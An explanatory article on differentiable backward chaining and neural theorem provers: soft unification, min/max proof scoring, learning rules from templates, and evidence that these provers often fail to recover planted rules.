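# Differentiable backward chaining for learning readable logical rules

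## Logical rules, chaining and learning from examples

Differentiable backward chaining is a family of machine-learning methods that structure neural networks like logic programs. Logic programs, best known from the language Prolog, consist of facts and if-then rules, and running one means searching for a proof. Prolog searches by backward chaining, which starts from the question, finds a rule that would answer it, and works back through that rule's conditions until only known facts remain. The differentiable version replaces the yes-or-no steps with numbers that vary smoothly, so gradient descent, which trains most neural networks, can adjust those numbers to fit examples. A person can then print what the network has learned as a list of rules.

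*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) described neural theorem provers, the networks at the centre of this subject. Neural networks usually cope well with messy data, but they store what they learn as numbers that people cannot read. Logic programs are readable, but someone has to write them or a search has to find them. A network that learns a readable rule from data, such as a rule about grandparents, would seem to have both advantages, but judging whether it does takes a little logic.

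### A family knowledge base

A fact is a statement about named things, such as parent(beth, morty), which means that Beth is a parent of Morty. The word in front is the predicate, the name of a relation, and the names in brackets are constants. A rule is an if-then statement with one conclusion, the head, and a list of conditions, the body. (Logicians call it a definite clause.) Rules contain variables, which start with a capital letter and can stand for anyone. The sign ":-" reads as "if" and a comma between conditions reads as "and". A knowledge base is simply a set of facts and rules:

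```
parent(rick, beth).
parent(beth, morty).
parent(beth, summer).
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

The last line means that, for any X, Y and Z, X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y. The example comes from *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020), except for Summer, added here to give the search something to reject.

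Backward chaining uses two operations, substitution and unification. A substitution replaces variables with particular terms. For example, applying {X/rick, Y/morty} to the head of the rule turns it into grandparent(rick, morty). Unification is the search for a substitution that makes two statements identical. For instance, parent(rick, Z) unifies with parent(rick, beth) when Z is replaced with beth. It does not unify with parent(beth, morty), because rick and beth are different constants, or with any statement about grandparents, because the predicates differ.

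In ordinary logic, different symbols don't match, however similar their meanings. Prolog treats "grandpa" and "grandfather" as no more alike than "grandpa" and "teapot". Soft unification, the central device of neural theorem provers, relaxes this restriction.

The language deliberately omits function symbols, which could build ever-longer names such as "the father of the father of Rick", so the number of possible facts is finite. Four people and two predicates give 32 possible facts, 16 for each predicate, counting pairs like parent(rick, rick). The knowledge base lists three of these, two more follow from the rule, and logic programs by convention treat the remaining 27 as false.

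### Proving a query forwards and backwards

Take the query grandparent(rick, morty). It is not among the facts, so something has to derive it.

Forward chaining begins with the facts and applies every rule in every way it can. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, define one round of it as a function on sets of statements. If S holds everything established so far and R is the set of rules, the next set is

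```
S  ∪  { head·θ  :  (head :- c1, ..., cm) is in R,
                   and c1·θ, ..., cm·θ are all in S }
```

where θ is a substitution and c1·θ is the first condition after applying it. In the family example S starts with the three parent facts. The substitution {X/rick, Z/beth, Y/morty} makes both conditions true, so grandparent(rick, morty) joins the set, and the same rule with Summer in place of Morty adds grandparent(rick, summer). A further round adds nothing, and the procedure stops. The query is in the final set, so it is true. In a language without function symbols forward chaining always stops like this, since it can only run through a finite stock of facts.

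Backward chaining begins at the other end. Rocktäschel and Riedel write it as two functions that call each other. The function "or" takes a goal and tries it against every fact and every rule head in the knowledge base; any one success is enough. When the goal unifies with a rule head, "or" hands the rule's body to the function "and", which has to prove every condition, and which does so by passing each one back to "or" as a new goal. On the query about Rick and Morty the search runs as follows:

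```
goal: grandparent(rick, morty)
  or:  unifies with the head of the rule     {X/rick, Y/morty}
    and: parent(rick, Z)
      or:  unifies with parent(rick, beth)   {Z/beth}
    and: parent(beth, morty)
      or:  identical to a known fact
proved
```

The second condition was parent(Z, morty) until the first one fixed Z. Because the conditions share variables, an early choice constrains the later conditions. If Rick had a second child, "or" would return two values for Z, and the search would have to try the rest of the body with each.

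Checked against all four entries in the knowledge base, the three goals above call for twelve attempts at unification, of which nine fail. Those failures are what keep the search cheap, because each one closes off a branch for good. (A prover that accepts partial matches loses most of this economy, which turns out to be expensive.)

Both procedures reached the same answer here, but forward chaining also derived a fact about Summer that the question didn't require, while backward chaining considered only what was relevant. The successful branch of backward chaining also serves as an explanation: Rick is Morty's grandparent because he is Beth's parent and Beth is Morty's parent.

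### Learning the rules from examples

So far a person has supplied the rule. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the study of how to learn rules from examples. Evans and Grefenstette state the problem using three sets of facts: background facts B, positive examples P, which the learned relation should include, and negative examples N, which it should exclude. A solution is a set of rules R such that B and R together imply every member of P and no member of N. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) calls a hypothesis complete if it meets the condition on P and consistent if it meets the condition on N.

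They illustrate this with a survey of four people. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. The rule "lego builders are happy" is complete but inconsistent, since it also implies that Bob is happy. "Estate agents are happy" is incomplete, since it misses Alice. The rule `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)` fits because its body includes both conditions. Real examples often contain mistakes, in which case there may be no sensible rule that satisfies the definition exactly. Most working systems therefore look for rules that imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

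A task from Evans and Grefenstette shows how much a few rules can do. The aim is to learn which numbers are even. The background consists of zero(0) and the successor facts succ(0, 1), succ(1, 2) and so on up to succ(9, 10). The positive examples are the even numbers from 0 to 10 and the negative examples are the odd numbers between them. One solution is:

```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), succ2(Y, X).
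succ2(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y).
```

The middle rule is recursive because the predicate in its head also appears in its body. The number 4 is even because 2 is even and 4 comes two after it; 2 is even because 0 is; and 0 is even by the first rule. The same reasoning works for numbers above 10, so Evans and Grefenstette tested on those numbers, where a program that had merely memorised the six positive examples would have failed. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) make the same point in *Turning 30* with the task of finding the last element of a list. Two rules, one of them recursive, handle lists of any length, whereas a learner without recursion needs a separate rule for each length.

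The solution also uses succ2, a relation meaning "two more than" that appears in neither the background nor the examples. The learner had to introduce it because the rule for even numbers is awkward to express without such a relation. This is called predicate invention. Early ILP systems were poor at it because, as Cropper and colleagues explain, it was unclear even how many arguments a new predicate should take, or in what order.

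In the family domain, when the background contains only mother and father facts and the target is grandparent, the system of Evans and Grefenstette invents an intermediate relation that holds if X is the father or mother of Y. This relation means "parent", but the system prints it as pred1. The name succ2 above, like "parent" here, was added for the reader. A person who inspects a learned program has to work out what each invented predicate means, which can take some effort when several are defined in terms of one another.

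### Templates, search and gradient descent

No learner considers every possible rule, because there are infinitely many. One common restriction is the rule template, a rule's shape with its predicates left open, which the designer fixes before learning begins. Cropper and Dumančić give the "chain" template (they use the term metarule):

```
P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), R(C, B).
```

Here P, Q and R stand for predicates that the learner must fill in. Setting P to grandparent and both Q and R to parent gives the family rule. Rocktäschel and Riedel use similar templates, written #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y), each preceded by the number of rules of that shape to learn. Evans and Grefenstette use looser templates, which specify how many extra variables the body may contain and whether it may use learned relations or only background ones, but not where each variable goes.

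Templates make the problem manageable, but they require the designer to guess part of the solution before the learner sees any data. Supplying the chain template means guessing that the target relation is a two-step path, and omitting a recursive template rules out the general solution to the last-element task. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates "the key weakness in existing ILP systems, ours included".

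Discrete and differentiable learners differ in how they choose among the rules that the templates allow. In one small problem that Evans and Grefenstette work through, a first template generates 8 candidate rules and a second generates 58. A program takes one rule from each, so there are 464 possible programs. A discrete learner treats each program as a separate object that either meets the requirements or does not, but it need not test them all. If a rule fails to cover a positive example, adding conditions cannot fix this, and if a rule covers a negative example, removing conditions cannot fix that, so the learner can rule out many programs at once. A differentiable learner combines programs during training rather than picking one. In its simplest form, it gives each of the 464 programs a weight, blends their predictions in proportion to those weights, measures how far the result is from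 the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. (Neural theorem provers instead adjust vectors that stand for the unknown predicates of a template, but the principle is the same.) This gives partial credit to programs that are nearly right, which a strict test does not. However, training can settle on a poor blend that no small step improves, so the same system on the same data may succeed from one random starting point and fail from another.

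### Models without readable rules

The usual alternative is a black-box sequence model, which takes its input as a string of items, such as the words of a story about a family. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the items in order and updates a list of numbers as it goes. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, relates the items to one another through many layers of arithmetic. Either can learn to answer that Rick is Morty's grandfather. But whatever general knowledge it uses is spread across its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the same weights help produce many other answers, so no identifiable part of the network corresponds to the grandparent rule. Evans and Grefenstette observe that it is hard to find out what such a network has learned, or how far it has generalised beyond its training data. A language model can write out its reasoning,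 but the same weights generate that text, and it need not match the computation behind the answer.

Evans and Grefenstette's ∂ILP, the best-known differentiable rule learner, chains forwards, whereas neural theorem provers chain backwards. They have much in common, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. For example, ∂ILP learned the even-number program above, but the original neural theorem prover could not have used it for numbers beyond 2. To prevent infinite loops, Rocktäschel and Riedel barred the prover from applying the same rule twice in a proof, and proving that 4 is even takes two applications of the recursive rule.

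Whether these systems are preferable to the alternatives depends on three questions. The first is whether differentiable learners still find the right rules when some of the training labels are wrong, and whether they do so better than discrete learners. The second is whether they answer the same reasoning problems as accurately as sequence models, especially problems longer than any in training. The third is whether the rules they print describe what the network actually computes well enough for a person to check it. A neural theorem prover uses vectors where a logic program has predicates, and it prints a rule by replacing each vector with the nearest known predicate. That predicate can still be far from the vector, so the printed rule may misdescribe the computation.

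## Scoring a proof when symbols match only approximately

Prolog treats grandpaOf and grandfatherOf as unrelated, so it cannot use a rule about grandfathers to answer a question about grandpas. A programmer could add a rule to link the two, but real data has many such pairs. Rocktäschel (2017) points out in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* that a symbolic prover cannot generalise beyond the facts and rules that someone has spelled out.

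Rocktäschel and Riedel instead give each symbol a vector and let two symbols match to the degree that their vectors are close. Their system, the neural theorem prover (NTP), leaves most of the rest of backward chaining unchanged.

### From distance to similarity

Every predicate and every constant has a vector, a list of numbers that starts out random and shifts during training. Variables have none, since a variable can stand for anything. To compare two fixed symbols, the NTP takes the straight-line distance between their vectors and turns it into a similarity:

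```
similarity = exp( -distance / (2μ²) )
```

The constant μ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Rocktäschel and Riedel set it to 1/√2, so 2μ² is 1 and the similarity is exp(-distance). Any symbol is at distance 0 from itself, so its similarity to itself is 1. A distance of 0.2 gives a similarity of 0.82, 0.5 gives 0.61, and 3 gives 0.05. Similarity never reaches 0, so while grandpaOf may match grandfatherOf well, it also matches neighborOf a little, and Abe matches Homer a little.

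Soft unification is older than the NTP. Researchers in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true, have studied it for years. Dundua and Kutsia (2025) give a recent version in *Higher-Order Pattern Unification Modulo Similarity Relations*. Their algorithm starts from a given table of similarities (say, 0.8 between the symbols f and g), scores a match by the lowest similarity it uses, and rejects any match that scores below a threshold chosen by the user. With the threshold at 1, it reduces to ordinary unification. Maene and De Raedt (2023) note in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* that fuzzy logic languages such as Bousi∼Prolog typically require the user to supply the table, and that gradient descent can't train these languages. The NTP has no threshold, and it computes its similarities from vectors, so training can change them.

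### The three modules

The NTP has three modules, "unify", "or" and "and", which pass a proof state between them. A proof state holds the substitutions made so far and a small neural network that computes the score of the partial proof. The search begins with no substitutions and a score of 1.

"Unify" takes two statements and a proof state, and returns a new proof state. It compares the statements position by position, starting with the predicates. Where either statement has a variable, it adds a substitution and leaves the score unchanged. Where both have fixed symbols, it computes their similarity and keeps the smaller of that similarity and the current score, so the score can never rise. In Rocktäschel and Riedel's example, the incoming score is 0.7 and the statements are grandpaOf(abe, bart) and s(Q, i), where Q is a variable and s and i are placeholders for symbols to be filled in later.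 "Unify" adds the substitution {Q/abe}, and the new score is the smallest of three numbers: 0.7, the similarity of grandpaOf to s, and the similarity of bart to i.

A mismatch between symbols therefore lowers the score but doesn't end the branch. "Unify" still fails if the two statements have different numbers of arguments, so parent(rick, beth) cannot match happy(alice).

"Or" takes a goal, a depth and a proof state, and returns a list of proof states. It searches the knowledge base as in ordinary backward chaining, treating a fact as a rule with an empty body, and collects every proof state that "and" returns.

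"And" takes a list of conditions, a depth and a proof state, and also returns a list of proof states. It passes each condition back to "or" with the depth reduced by one, then continues with the remaining conditions once for every state that "or" returns.

Because so few unifications fail, the NTP relies on a depth limit and a cycle check to cut the search short. "And" fails whenever it receives a depth of 0, even if it has no conditions left to prove. Rocktäschel and Riedel start the search at depth 2 in their experiments, so a proof can apply at most one rule. Facts can satisfy that rule's conditions at depth 1, but a second rule nested inside the first would need facts at depth 0, where "and" fails.

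The cycle check tests whether a variable already has a value. A rule's variables keep the same names every time the prover uses the rule, so a second use in the same proof would assign a value to a variable such as X again, and the prover abandons that branch. This restriction rules out the recursive program for even numbers. Rocktäschel and Riedel call the check a simple heuristic and leave better loop detection to future work.

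Once "or" has returned its list for the original goal, the NTP takes the highest score in it:

```
score of a proof = the minimum similarity among its matches
score of a query = the maximum score among its proofs
```

The NTP scores a proof by the minimum of its match scores, which acts as "and" because every match has to hold. It then takes the maximum over all proofs, which acts as "or" because one good proof is enough. Equivalently, it picks the proof whose largest distance between matched symbols is smallest.

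Rocktäschel and Riedel run the modules only once, before training, on a goal with blanks for its predicate and its two constants. This works because mismatched symbols never make a proof fail, so which proofs exist depends on the knowledge base and the shape of the goal, but not on which predicate and constants fill the blanks. The modules produce a fixed network of distances, minimums and maximums. To answer a query, the system fills in the blanks and computes the network's output. A query with a variable, such as "who is Bart's grandpa?", has a different shape and needs its own network.

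### One query and its six proofs

Take two facts and a rule:

```
fatherOf(abe, homer).
fatherOf(homer, bart).
grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y).
```

The query is grandpaOf(abe, bart). Prolog would fail on it twice over. No fact or rule head contains grandpaOf, and even a query about grandfatherOf would get stuck at parentOf, which appears in no fact. For the NTP, suppose that grandpaOf lies 0.2 from grandfatherOf and parentOf lies 0.5 from fatherOf. The best proof then runs as follows:

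```

match   score so far
grandpaOf(abe, bart)  ~  grandfatherOf(X, Y)           0.82    0.82
    {X/abe, Y/bart}
fatherOf(abe, Z)      ~  fatherOf(abe, homer)          1       0.82
    {Z/homer}
parentOf(homer, bart) ~  fatherOf(homer, bart)         0.61    0.61
```

The proof scores 0.61, the similarity of parentOf to fatherOf. Neither the good match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf nor the perfect match in the middle raises the score.

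The NTP also considers proofs that no person would offer. It can skip the rule and match the query directly to a fact, or it can use the rule with the wrong facts. To score these, suppose that grandpaOf lies 1.2 from fatherOf, and that Abe, Homer and Bart each lie 1.0 from the other two. At a starting depth of 2 there are exactly six proofs:

| Route | Weakest match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, then fatherOf(abe, homer) and fatherOf(homer, bart) | parentOf with fatherOf | 0.61 |
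| Rule, then fatherOf(abe, homer) for both conditions | two different people | 0.37 |
| Rule, then fatherOf(homer, bart) for both conditions | two different people | 0.37 |
| Rule, then fatherOf(homer, bart) and fatherOf(abe, homer) | two different people | 0.37 |
| Direct match to fatherOf(abe, homer) | grandpaOf with fatherOf | 0.30 |
| Direct match to fatherOf(homer, bart) | grandpaOf with fatherOf | 0.30 |

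The sensible proof has the highest score, 0.61, which becomes the query's score. A threshold of 0.4, of the kind that Dundua and Kutsia use, would have discarded the other five proofs. The NTP scores them all, which soon takes a lot of computation as the knowledge base grows.

Only symbols can match approximately; variables still take exact values. When the prover matches fatherOf(abe, Z) to fatherOf(homer, bart), it penalizes the proof for treating Abe as Homer, but Z becomes Bart, and the next condition is about Bart. If two facts suggest different values for Z, the prover follows two separate proofs rather than blending the values. The highest-scoring proof therefore reads like an ordinary one, with a few approximate matches that a reader can inspect.

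The order of the arguments is also still symbolic, which can produce some strange matches. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a survey, gives the example of proving child(bob, an) from the fact mother(an, bob). Because the prover can't swap the arguments, a direct match has to treat "child" as similar to "mother" and Bob as similar to An. A rule that swaps the arguments would give a much more natural proof. The NTP can construct both kinds of proof and uses whichever has the higher score.

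### Why 0.61 is not a probability

The score lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 for true facts and towards 0 for false ones. However, De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, warn against reading it as a normalised probability. A score of 0.61 does not mean there is a 61% chance that Abe is Bart's grandpa. If μ were 1 instead of 1/√2, the same vectors would give the same proof a score of 0.78, even though the order of the six proofs and the evidence about Abe would be unchanged.

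Minimum and maximum also don't combine numbers the way probabilities combine. Maene and De Raedt use an example in which an earthquake has probability 0.2, a landslide has probability 0.1, either one sets off an alarm, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and calls if she does. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the chance that Mary calls is half that, 0.14. Minimum and maximum give 0.2, because Mary's 0.5 is larger than the earthquake's 0.2 and so doesn't affect the minimum, and the landslide proof scores only 0.1 and so doesn't affect the maximum.

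This needn't matter if all anyone wants is to rank answers. But Maene and De Raedt also show that two knowledge bases with the same logical content can give the same query different scores, which is harder to shrug off. Their first program says that everything in a list equals itself:

```
eq(X, X) :- p(X).
p(a).  p(b).  p(c).
```

The second program replaces the rule with the three facts eq(a, a), eq(b, b) and eq(c, c), and keeps the rest. In ordinary logic, the two programs imply the same statements. Suppose the query is eq(a, b), and c lies halfway between a and b, 0.5 from each. The first program has to match a with b, which are 1.0 apart, and scores 0.37. The second can match the query to eq(c, c), which takes two matches at distance 0.5, and scores 0.61. So rewriting a knowledge base in a logically equivalent form may still change the answers.

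Matching a to c and then c to b can score higher than matching a to b directly. Dundua and Kutsia avoid this by requiring that the similarity of a to b be at least the smaller of the similarities of a to c and of c to b. The function exp(-distance) does not meet that requirement, and there is a good reason not to impose it. Maene and De Raedt prove that, with the minimum, it would prevent any symbol from lying between two others. Grey, for instance, could not be closer to both white and black than white and black are to each other. The NTP's vectors can place grey between white and black, but they also allow indirect matches to score higher than direct ones.

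Multiplying the similarities would remove the reward, because the two steps through c would then score exp(-0.5) × exp(-0.5) = exp(-1), the same as the direct match. Maene and De Raedt build their system, DeepSoftLog, on this observation, and combine both matches and proofs as probabilities. Unlike taking a maximum, this often makes exact inference intractable, because different proofs can share facts and adding up their probabilities would count the shared parts twice.

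### Which vectors get a gradient

The gradient measures how a small change in each vector affects the score. In the example about Abe, reducing the distance between parentOf and fatherOf from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the query's score from 0.61 to 0.67. Reducing the distance between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf from 0.2 to 0.1 does not change the score, because that match was not the weakest. Slightly improving any of the other five proofs does not change it either, because none of them was the best.

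Each training query therefore sends a gradient through only one match, the weakest in the best proof, and moves only the two vectors in that match. Training pulls parentOf and fatherOf together if the query is true and pushes them apart if it is false, even if the error is in the match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf. Once parentOf comes within 0.2 of fatherOf, the match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf becomes the weakest, and training adjusts that one instead.

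Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, study the same operations in a related setting, where logical formulas guide the training of a neural network. They call a function "single-passing" if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative, and they prove that any combination of such functions is also single-passing. Combining minimums and maximums therefore never spreads the gradient across several inputs. They also note that this is wasteful, because the network must compute every input to find the one that receives a gradient. In the example, that means scoring six proofs to adjust one match.

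Multiplying the similarities within a proof would give every match some gradient, but Rocktäschel says that gradients would probably explode in long proofs and make training unstable. This seems doubtful, because the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the product of the other factors, which cannot exceed 1 if they all lie between 0 and 1. Van Krieken and colleagues worry instead that long products make gradients vanish. For true facts, multiplication would mostly avoid this problem, because the NTP's training loss for a true fact is minus the logarithm of its score. The loss would then be the sum of the distances in the proof, and its derivative with respect to each distance would be 1.

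The minimum still has an advantage, which is that it doesn't lower a proof's score just for being long. Ten matches at a distance of 0.5 would have a product of only 0.007. But the minimum gives those ten mediocre matches 0.61, the same score as a single one, which seems too high. *NLProlog (2019)*, which describes a related prover for answering questions about text, allows either operation within a proof and, like the NTP, takes the maximum across proofs.

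Maene and De Raedt tested the effect of using the minimum and maximum in DeepSoftLog. The task was to infer which region of the world a country is in from facts about its neighbours. The area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 97.67 to 23.73, and training no longer converged properly. However, their comparison lists the original NTP, which uses the same two operations, at 87.40 on the same task. The minimum and maximum can therefore make learning much harder without preventing it, and some of the damage in DeepSoftLog must come from how they interact with the rest of that system.

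Taking the maximum causes another problem, which de Jong and Sha describe as "winner-takes-all". The vectors start out random, so luck partly determines which proof scores highest at first. Suppose the direct match between the query and a fact had started at 0.65 instead of 0.30. It would have beaten the rule's 0.61, and each training step on that query would have raised it further by pulling together symbols that don't mean the same thing. The proof that uses the rule would have received no gradient from the query. The NTP would then answer the query about Abe and Bart correctly without having learned anything about grandfathers.

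## Learning rules by gradient descent through proofs

In the example about Abe and Bart, a person had written the rule about grandfathers, and training only adjusted the vectors of its predicates. The NTP can also start without the rule. Rocktäschel and Riedel give it rules whose predicates are blank, and gradient descent fills in the blanks while it trains everything else.

### From a template to a trainable rule

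Take the chain template:

```
#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y).
```

Each blank gets its own vector, which starts out random and belongs to no known predicate. The prover treats the filled-in template like any other rule. To prove grandpaOf(abe, bart), it compares the vector of grandpaOf with the vector of #1, and it compares #2 and #3 with the predicates of known facts. Soft unification does not require symbols to be identical, so it can handle a predicate that has a vector but no name. If training moves #1 close to grandfatherOf, #2 close to fatherOf and #3 close to parentOf, the NTP has learned the rule.

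The NTP trains several copies of each template, each with a different random start. For three of their four knowledge bases, Rocktäschel and Riedel used 20 copies each of three templates: one relation implies another, one relation implies another with the arguments swapped, and the chain. For the fourth, about countries, they used narrower templates, including #1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #2(Z, Y), which forces both conditions to use the same predicate. The easiest countries task needs a rule of exactly this shape, so they had built much of the answer into the template.

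### Invented falsehoods and hidden facts

A knowledge base usually lists only true facts, but training also needs false ones. The NTP makes them by corruption. It takes a known fact such as locatedIn(france, europe), replaces one or both constants at random, and keeps the result if it is not in the knowledge base. Each training batch contains 10 known facts and 40 corrupted ones, and the corrupted ones are new every time. A few of them will be true by accident, because the knowledge base is incomplete. (If it were complete, there would be no missing facts to predict.)

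The loss for each fact depends on its score:

```
known fact:      loss = -log(score)
corrupted fact:  loss = -log(1 - score)
```

A score of 0.61 gives a loss of about 0.5 if the fact is known and about 0.9 if it is corrupted. The gradient with respect to the weakest match's distance always has size 1 for a known fact, but for a corrupted fact its size falls from about 1.5 at a distance of 0.5 to about 0.05 at a distance of 3. Corrupted facts therefore affect training mostly when the prover gives them high scores.

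Every known fact is in the knowledge base, so the NTP can match it with itself, score 1 and learn nothing. Rocktäschel and Riedel prevent this by setting the score of that one match to 0 while the NTP is trying to prove the fact, so it has to find a proof from other facts and rules.

The search can also require too much computation. With 1,000 facts, each of a chain rule's two conditions can match any of them, which makes a million proofs for one rule, though only one proof in the whole search will receive a gradient. The NTP therefore keeps only the K best matches for the first condition and continues from those. This can miss the best proof, but Rocktäschel and Riedel expect it to be a close approximation if K is large enough.

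### Help from a model without rules

When all the vectors are random, so are the scores, and each fact moves only two vectors at a time. Learning that grandpaOf resembles grandfatherOf can take a long time this way. Rocktäschel and Riedel speed it up by training the NTP jointly with ComplEx, a link prediction model, which scores a fact directly from the vectors of its symbols without constructing a proof. The vectors consist of complex numbers, and for a predicate s and constants i and j the score is

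```
σ( Re( Σ  s_k · i_k · conj(j_k) ) )
```

The sum runs over the positions k in the vectors, conj flips the sign of the imaginary part, Re takes the real part, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Applying conj only to the second constant lets s(i, j) and s(j, i) have different scores, which is necessary for a relation like fatherOf.

The two models share their vectors, and training minimises the sum of their losses. ComplEx gives the NTP a smoother signal because ComplEx's score depends on all three vectors rather than only the weakest match. But it is trained only on known predicates, so it cannot fill in #1, #2 and #3 directly. Only the NTP makes predictions at test time. Rocktäschel and Riedel call the jointly trained version NTPλ.

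### Printing a learned rule

After training, the NTP replaces each blank with the known predicate whose vector is nearest. It prints the resulting rule with a confidence, which is the lowest similarity among these replacements. Suppose #1 is at distance 0.1 from grandfatherOf, #2 is at distance 0.2 from fatherOf, and #3 is at distance 0.4 from parentOf. The similarities are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.67, so the NTP prints the grandfather rule with a confidence of 0.67.

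No proof that uses this rule can score above 0.67, because known facts contain only known predicates and none of those is closer to #3 than parentOf. The confidence does not measure how often the rule is right, so a rule with a confidence of 0.99 could still be false half the time.

### The results of 2017

The experiments used four small knowledge bases. Countries has 1,158 facts about where 244 countries are and which are neighbours. Kinship describes family relations among the Alyawarra, an Aboriginal Australian people. Nations describes relations between 14 countries, and UMLS contains medical concepts.

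Countries has three tasks, and in each the prover must infer the regions of 20 test countries. In S1, the knowledge base keeps each test country's subregion, so the prover can reason, for example, from Western Europe to Europe. S2 removes the subregions, leaving the neighbours as evidence. S3 also removes the regions of training countries that neighbour a test country, so the prover has to go through neighbours of neighbours.

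The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Countries, with the standard deviation over ten runs, and the mean reciprocal rank for the other datasets. To compute the latter, Rocktäschel and Riedel ranked each held-out fact against all its corruptions and averaged the reciprocals of the ranks, so a perfect score is 1.

| Task | ComplEx | NTP | NTPλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | 99.37 ± 0.4 | 90.83 ± 15.4 | 100.00 ± 0.0 |
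| Countries S2 | 87.95 ± 2.8 | 87.40 ± 11.7 | 93.04 ± 0.4 |
| Countries S3 | 48.44 ± 6.3 | 56.68 ± 17.6 | 77.26 ± 17.0 |
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The plain NTP's scores varied widely between runs. On S1 their standard deviation was 15.4, against 0.4 for ComplEx, and since no run can score above 100, some must have scored far below the average. Rocktäschel and Riedel acknowledged that the plain version did not work particularly well, and took this as evidence that a prover needs an auxiliary loss. Joint training removed nearly all of the variation on S1 and S2, but not on S3.

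They also wrote that their model beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases, which seems a little generous. NTPλ clearly won on Countries and UMLS. ComplEx had a slightly higher mean reciprocal rank on Kinship and Nations, though NTPλ did better on some other measures. On Kinship, for example, it ranked the true fact first more often.

The attraction was that the NTP also printed rules like these, with their confidences:

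```
0.90  locatedIn(X, Y) :- locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y).
0.63  locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y).
0.32  locatedIn(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), neighborOf(Z, W),
                         locatedIn(W, Y).
0.98  term15(X, Y) :- term5(Y, X).
```

The first three are the rules that S1, S2 and S3 require. The second is a sensible guess but isn't always true, because neighbouring countries can lie in different regions. The last comes from Kinship, whose predicates are anonymous, so a person can read the rule without learning anything about families. From UMLS, the NTP learned with a confidence of 0.88 that if one thing interacts with a second and the second interacts with a third, then the first interacts with the third. This rule looks medically doubtful.

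These scores are now of historical interest, since Maene and De Raedt report 97.90 ± 1.00 on S3 for DeepSoftLog with the same rule templates. A more lasting problem is that the correct rules were known only for Countries, where the designers built each task around one and could check that the NTP had found it. Nobody could count how many correct rules the NTP had missed on the other knowledge bases.

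### Planting rules and looking for them

De Jong and Sha avoided this problem by generating synthetic data. They assigned truth values at random, so that each one-argument predicate held for about half of the constants. They then planted one rule, such as p(X) :- q(X), r(X), by making p true wherever q and r were both true. The knowledge base had five predicates. They gave the NTP three copies of the correct template and trained it 50 times in each setting.

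They then measured recall and fact prediction separately. Recall is the share of planted rules that the NTP printed after training. For fact prediction, they held out some facts that the planted rule implies and computed the ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a true fact scores higher than a corrupted one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

For rules with one condition, recall was 0.48 with one-argument predicates and 0.58 with two-argument predicates. With two conditions it fell to 0.04 and 0.02, and with three conditions it was 0.02. These lower figures are about what random guessing would achieve. Five predicates can fill a head and two conditions in 125 ways, so three random rules would include the planted one about 2% of the time, or 5% if the order of the conditions doesn't matter.

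Fact prediction looked much better, with ROC-AUCs of 0.81 and 0.89 with two conditions, and 0.81 with three. De Jong and Sha suggest that the NTP placed related predicates close together and matched them directly, without using a rule.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose the NTP gives p and q the same vector and ignores r. It then scores p(x) highly whenever q(x) is a known fact. The planted rule implies every test fact, so q(x) is known for all of them. Among the constants for which p is false, one third have q. A test fact therefore scores higher than two thirds of its corruptions and ties with the rest, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.83. De Jong and Sha measured 0.81. For two-argument predicates, which they made true a quarter of the time, the same calculation gives 0.90, and they measured 0.89. For three conditions it gives 0.79, and they measured 0.81. So the shortcut alone would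 predict about as well as the NTP did.

More data did not help it find the rule. Going from 50 constants to 800 raised the ROC-AUC for two conditions from 0.71 to 0.81, but recall rose only from 0 to 0.02. More copies of the template did not help either. With 50 copies instead of 3, recall for two conditions was still only 0.06, and a larger share of the printed rules was wrong.

### How the wrong proof gets ahead

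De Jong and Sha trace the failure to the winner-takes-all effect. In their example, the planted rule is HasSibling(X) :- HasBrother(X), the trainable rule is B(X) :- A(X), and the NTP has to prove HasSibling(emily) from HasBrother(emily). It can use the trainable rule, matching HasSibling with B and HasBrother with A, or match HasSibling directly with HasBrother. If the direct match starts with the higher score, it receives the whole gradient, and A and B are not updated.

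The direct match also has an advantage from the start, because it requires only one pair of random vectors to be close, while the rule requires two. A rule with two conditions requires three close pairs at once, and each condition can also be matched directly.

If this explanation is right, the outcome should depend heavily on the random start, and De Jong and Sha found that it did. For one-condition rules with one-argument predicates, redrawing the starting vectors gave recall a standard deviation of 0.39. Runs either found the rule with near-perfect confidence or ended with a confidence close to zero. De Jong and Sha also took the trainable rule that happened to start closest to the planted one and moved its vectors closer still. Halving the distance raised recall for two-condition rules from 0 to 0.90. The correct rule was therefore a stable solution that the NTP could represent, but ordinary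 training rarely reached it.

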